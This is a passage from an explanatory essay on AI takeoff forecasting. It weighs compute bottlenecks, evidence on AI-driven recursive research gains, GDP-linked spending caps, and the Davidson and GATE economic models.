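| 2.58 | 35x |
| 1 | 10x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute in response to the large fall in the price of compute relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. They got σ = 2.58, which would make a software explosion plausible.

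They then accounted for experiments needing more compute as models grow. If researchers have to test ideas on something close to a full-sized model, the relevant input is the number of such tests a company can run, not its total compute. This change gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

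The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the data contain no variation in the quantity that the second version is about. The assumed ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3.

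The equal weights in the table are also a guess. Compute has grown much faster than staff, so developers may now be short of researchers. In that case, even if σ is low, AI researchers could bring a large gain before a shortage of compute limited progress.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. With compute fixed, progress accelerates if

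return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about 3x a year. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points of capability, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

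They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, since the engineers probably overestimated the effect and their work is only part of what research needs.

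But the average hides any change over time. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. That suggests OpenAI now values AI labour enough to give up some compute for it, although nobody outside the company knows how large that share is now.

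They also list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against an acceleration, and the newest theory doesn't settle whether those bottlenecks would prevent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only how AI labour could replace human labour, and acknowledges that compute for experiments might be the real constraint.

On this evidence, forecasters should treat the link between compute and software progress as an uncertain input, like the cap itself. In some simulated futures, software progress should continue at its own pace, and in others it should slow with compute. In a few, AI should speed it up once effective compute is high enough to automate the research. Assuming that software improves 3x a year in every simulated future, as many models do, makes the forecast look less sensitive to the cap than it is.

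### A cap that grows with the economy

AI could also raise the ceiling itself. A cap stated as a share of GDP rises whenever GDP does, so faster growth allows bigger training runs without any change in the percentage. After ten years, 1% of American GDP would be

- at 3% growth: $305 billion × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $410 billion
- at 10% growth: $305 billion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $790 billion

The faster economy allows a run 1.9 times as expensive, a gain of 0.29 OOMs. If developers would reach a threshold about then, the gain lets them reach it five or six months sooner if software keeps improving 3x a year, and two years sooner if software depends on compute alone. Faster growth barely delays the date when the cap binds. If the largest run costs $2.6 billion today and grows 2.7x a year, it reaches 1% of GDP in 4.9 years at 3% GDP growth and 5.3 years at 10%.

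Even very different views of AI's economic effect change the cap by a limited amount. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. Added to 3% growth, these would put the 1% cap at about $410 billion or $5.3 trillion after ten years, a 13-fold gap that is only slightly larger than the tenfold cut used in the earlier examples.

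Timing weakens the effect further. Under Cotra's definition of transformative AI, most of the extra GDP comes after the event she was forecasting, so only growth from earlier, weaker systems can help pay for the training run that produces transformative AI. Even very capable AI might add little to GDP for years if regulation or slow adoption keeps companies from using it.

The percentage of GDP spent on computing can change much sooner than GDP itself, because investors pay for computing in the hope of future returns. Raising the cap from 1% to 3% of GDP adds 0.48 OOMs at once, more than ten years of 10% GDP growth would. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI boom has already doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. A forecaster who wants the ceiling to respond to AI should therefore focus on how the share changes as AI proves useful.

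### Models in which investment responds

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023 while he was at Open Philanthropy, includes these responses. Cotra's model stops when a developer can afford one transformative system, while Davidson's follows AI from doing a small part of the economy's work to doing nearly all of it. As Davidson and Houlden describe it, the model covers software, hardware research and rising spending on compute, and allows for AI that automates only part of the work. It still has ceilings on spending and hardware, but how fast the world approaches them depends on what AI can already do.

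A central quantity in the model is the "FLOP gap", the number of OOMs of effective compute between AI that begins to affect the economy significantly and AI that can do every task. If the gap is four OOMs, developers cross it in roughly four years at recent growth of about one OOM a year. If a spending cap binds at the start of the gap, crossing takes six and a half years if software progress is independent of compute and about 14 if it depends on compute. Investment that responds to AI would shorten these times, since each task AI automates gives companies a reason to buy more chips and adds to the labour available for research.

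*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, uses the same gap and adds a full simulated economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI to make households as well off as possible over time. The model doesn't cap AI's share of GDP, so the planner keeps spending on AI as long as the expected benefits justify it.

Several limits hold the planner back. Rapid expansion costs more per chip, which represents shortages and construction delays:

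cost of expansion ∝ [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (a × χ)

Here x is the yearly addition as a fraction of the existing stock, and a and χ set how steeply the cost rises. For example, with a = 1 and χ = 2, doubling the stock in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price per chip, and quadrupling it costs 2.5 times. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, which makes rapid growth even more expensive. These rising costs have much the same effect as the long lead times discussed earlier, except that the planner can pay to go faster.

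Hardware and software each have a maximum efficiency, and their growth slows in proportion to the orders of magnitude (OOMs) that remain. With six OOMs of room and initial growth of 0.12 OOMs a year, hardware would gain only 3.8 OOMs in 50 years, compared with all six in Cotra's forecast.

GATE also caps the world's total computation at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, because computers give off heat. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying its estimate of the best possible CMOS efficiency by 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth in a year. The cap uses the saturating curve described earlier, with k = 1. The limit is about 300 million times what all AI chips sold through 2025 could do in a year, so it has no effect on forecasts for the next few decades.

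### What GATE projects

GATE, which Epoch AI published in March 2025, projects that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at that time. The model's planner spends the money before most of the benefits arrive because it expects automation to pay for the investment later. Even with modest returns to research on chips and software, effective compute grows enough to automate most tasks within two decades. During that period, economic growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

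This goes beyond Cotra's spending cap of 1% of American GDP for a single run, though by less than the percentages suggest. Ten percent of world GDP is about $11.7 trillion a year. If one developer used 26% of the chips bought in a year for a 100-day run, and the chips lasted four years, the run would cost about $210 billion, or 0.7% of American GDP. A single run would reach Cotra's cap after about 18 months of buying at that rate.

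Reviewers agreed more about the model's design than about its numbers. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praised it for taking seriously physical limits and the tasks that still need people, which he thought technology leaders often ignore. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper, found its default scenario hard to believe because it has the world economy growing 23% in 2027.

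Epoch AI accepts that some of GATE's outputs are unrealistic. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. That is more than 30 times the share of world output that the four big technology companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. GATE assumes that software can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes growth too fast. It also leaves out progress in every other technology, which makes growth too slow. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how the model's parts interact, not as forecasts. A follow-up, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), nevertheless argues that the model gives grounds for moderate optimism about growth and supports much larger investments than today's.

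The planner is the most doubtful part of GATE for choosing a cap. By default, it is assumed to know how much compute automation requires and can direct the whole world's savings. Real investors don't know the requirement or how much of the benefit they would keep. An optional setting makes the requirement uncertain, which can hold back large early investments. GATE's 10% figure is best treated as an estimate of what might be worth spending if everyone agreed that AI would automate the economy, and belongs in the upper tail of a distribution for the cap.

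Public opposition could lower the ceiling even as AI's value rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes voters who object to construction, and their objections may grow as AI takes over more work.
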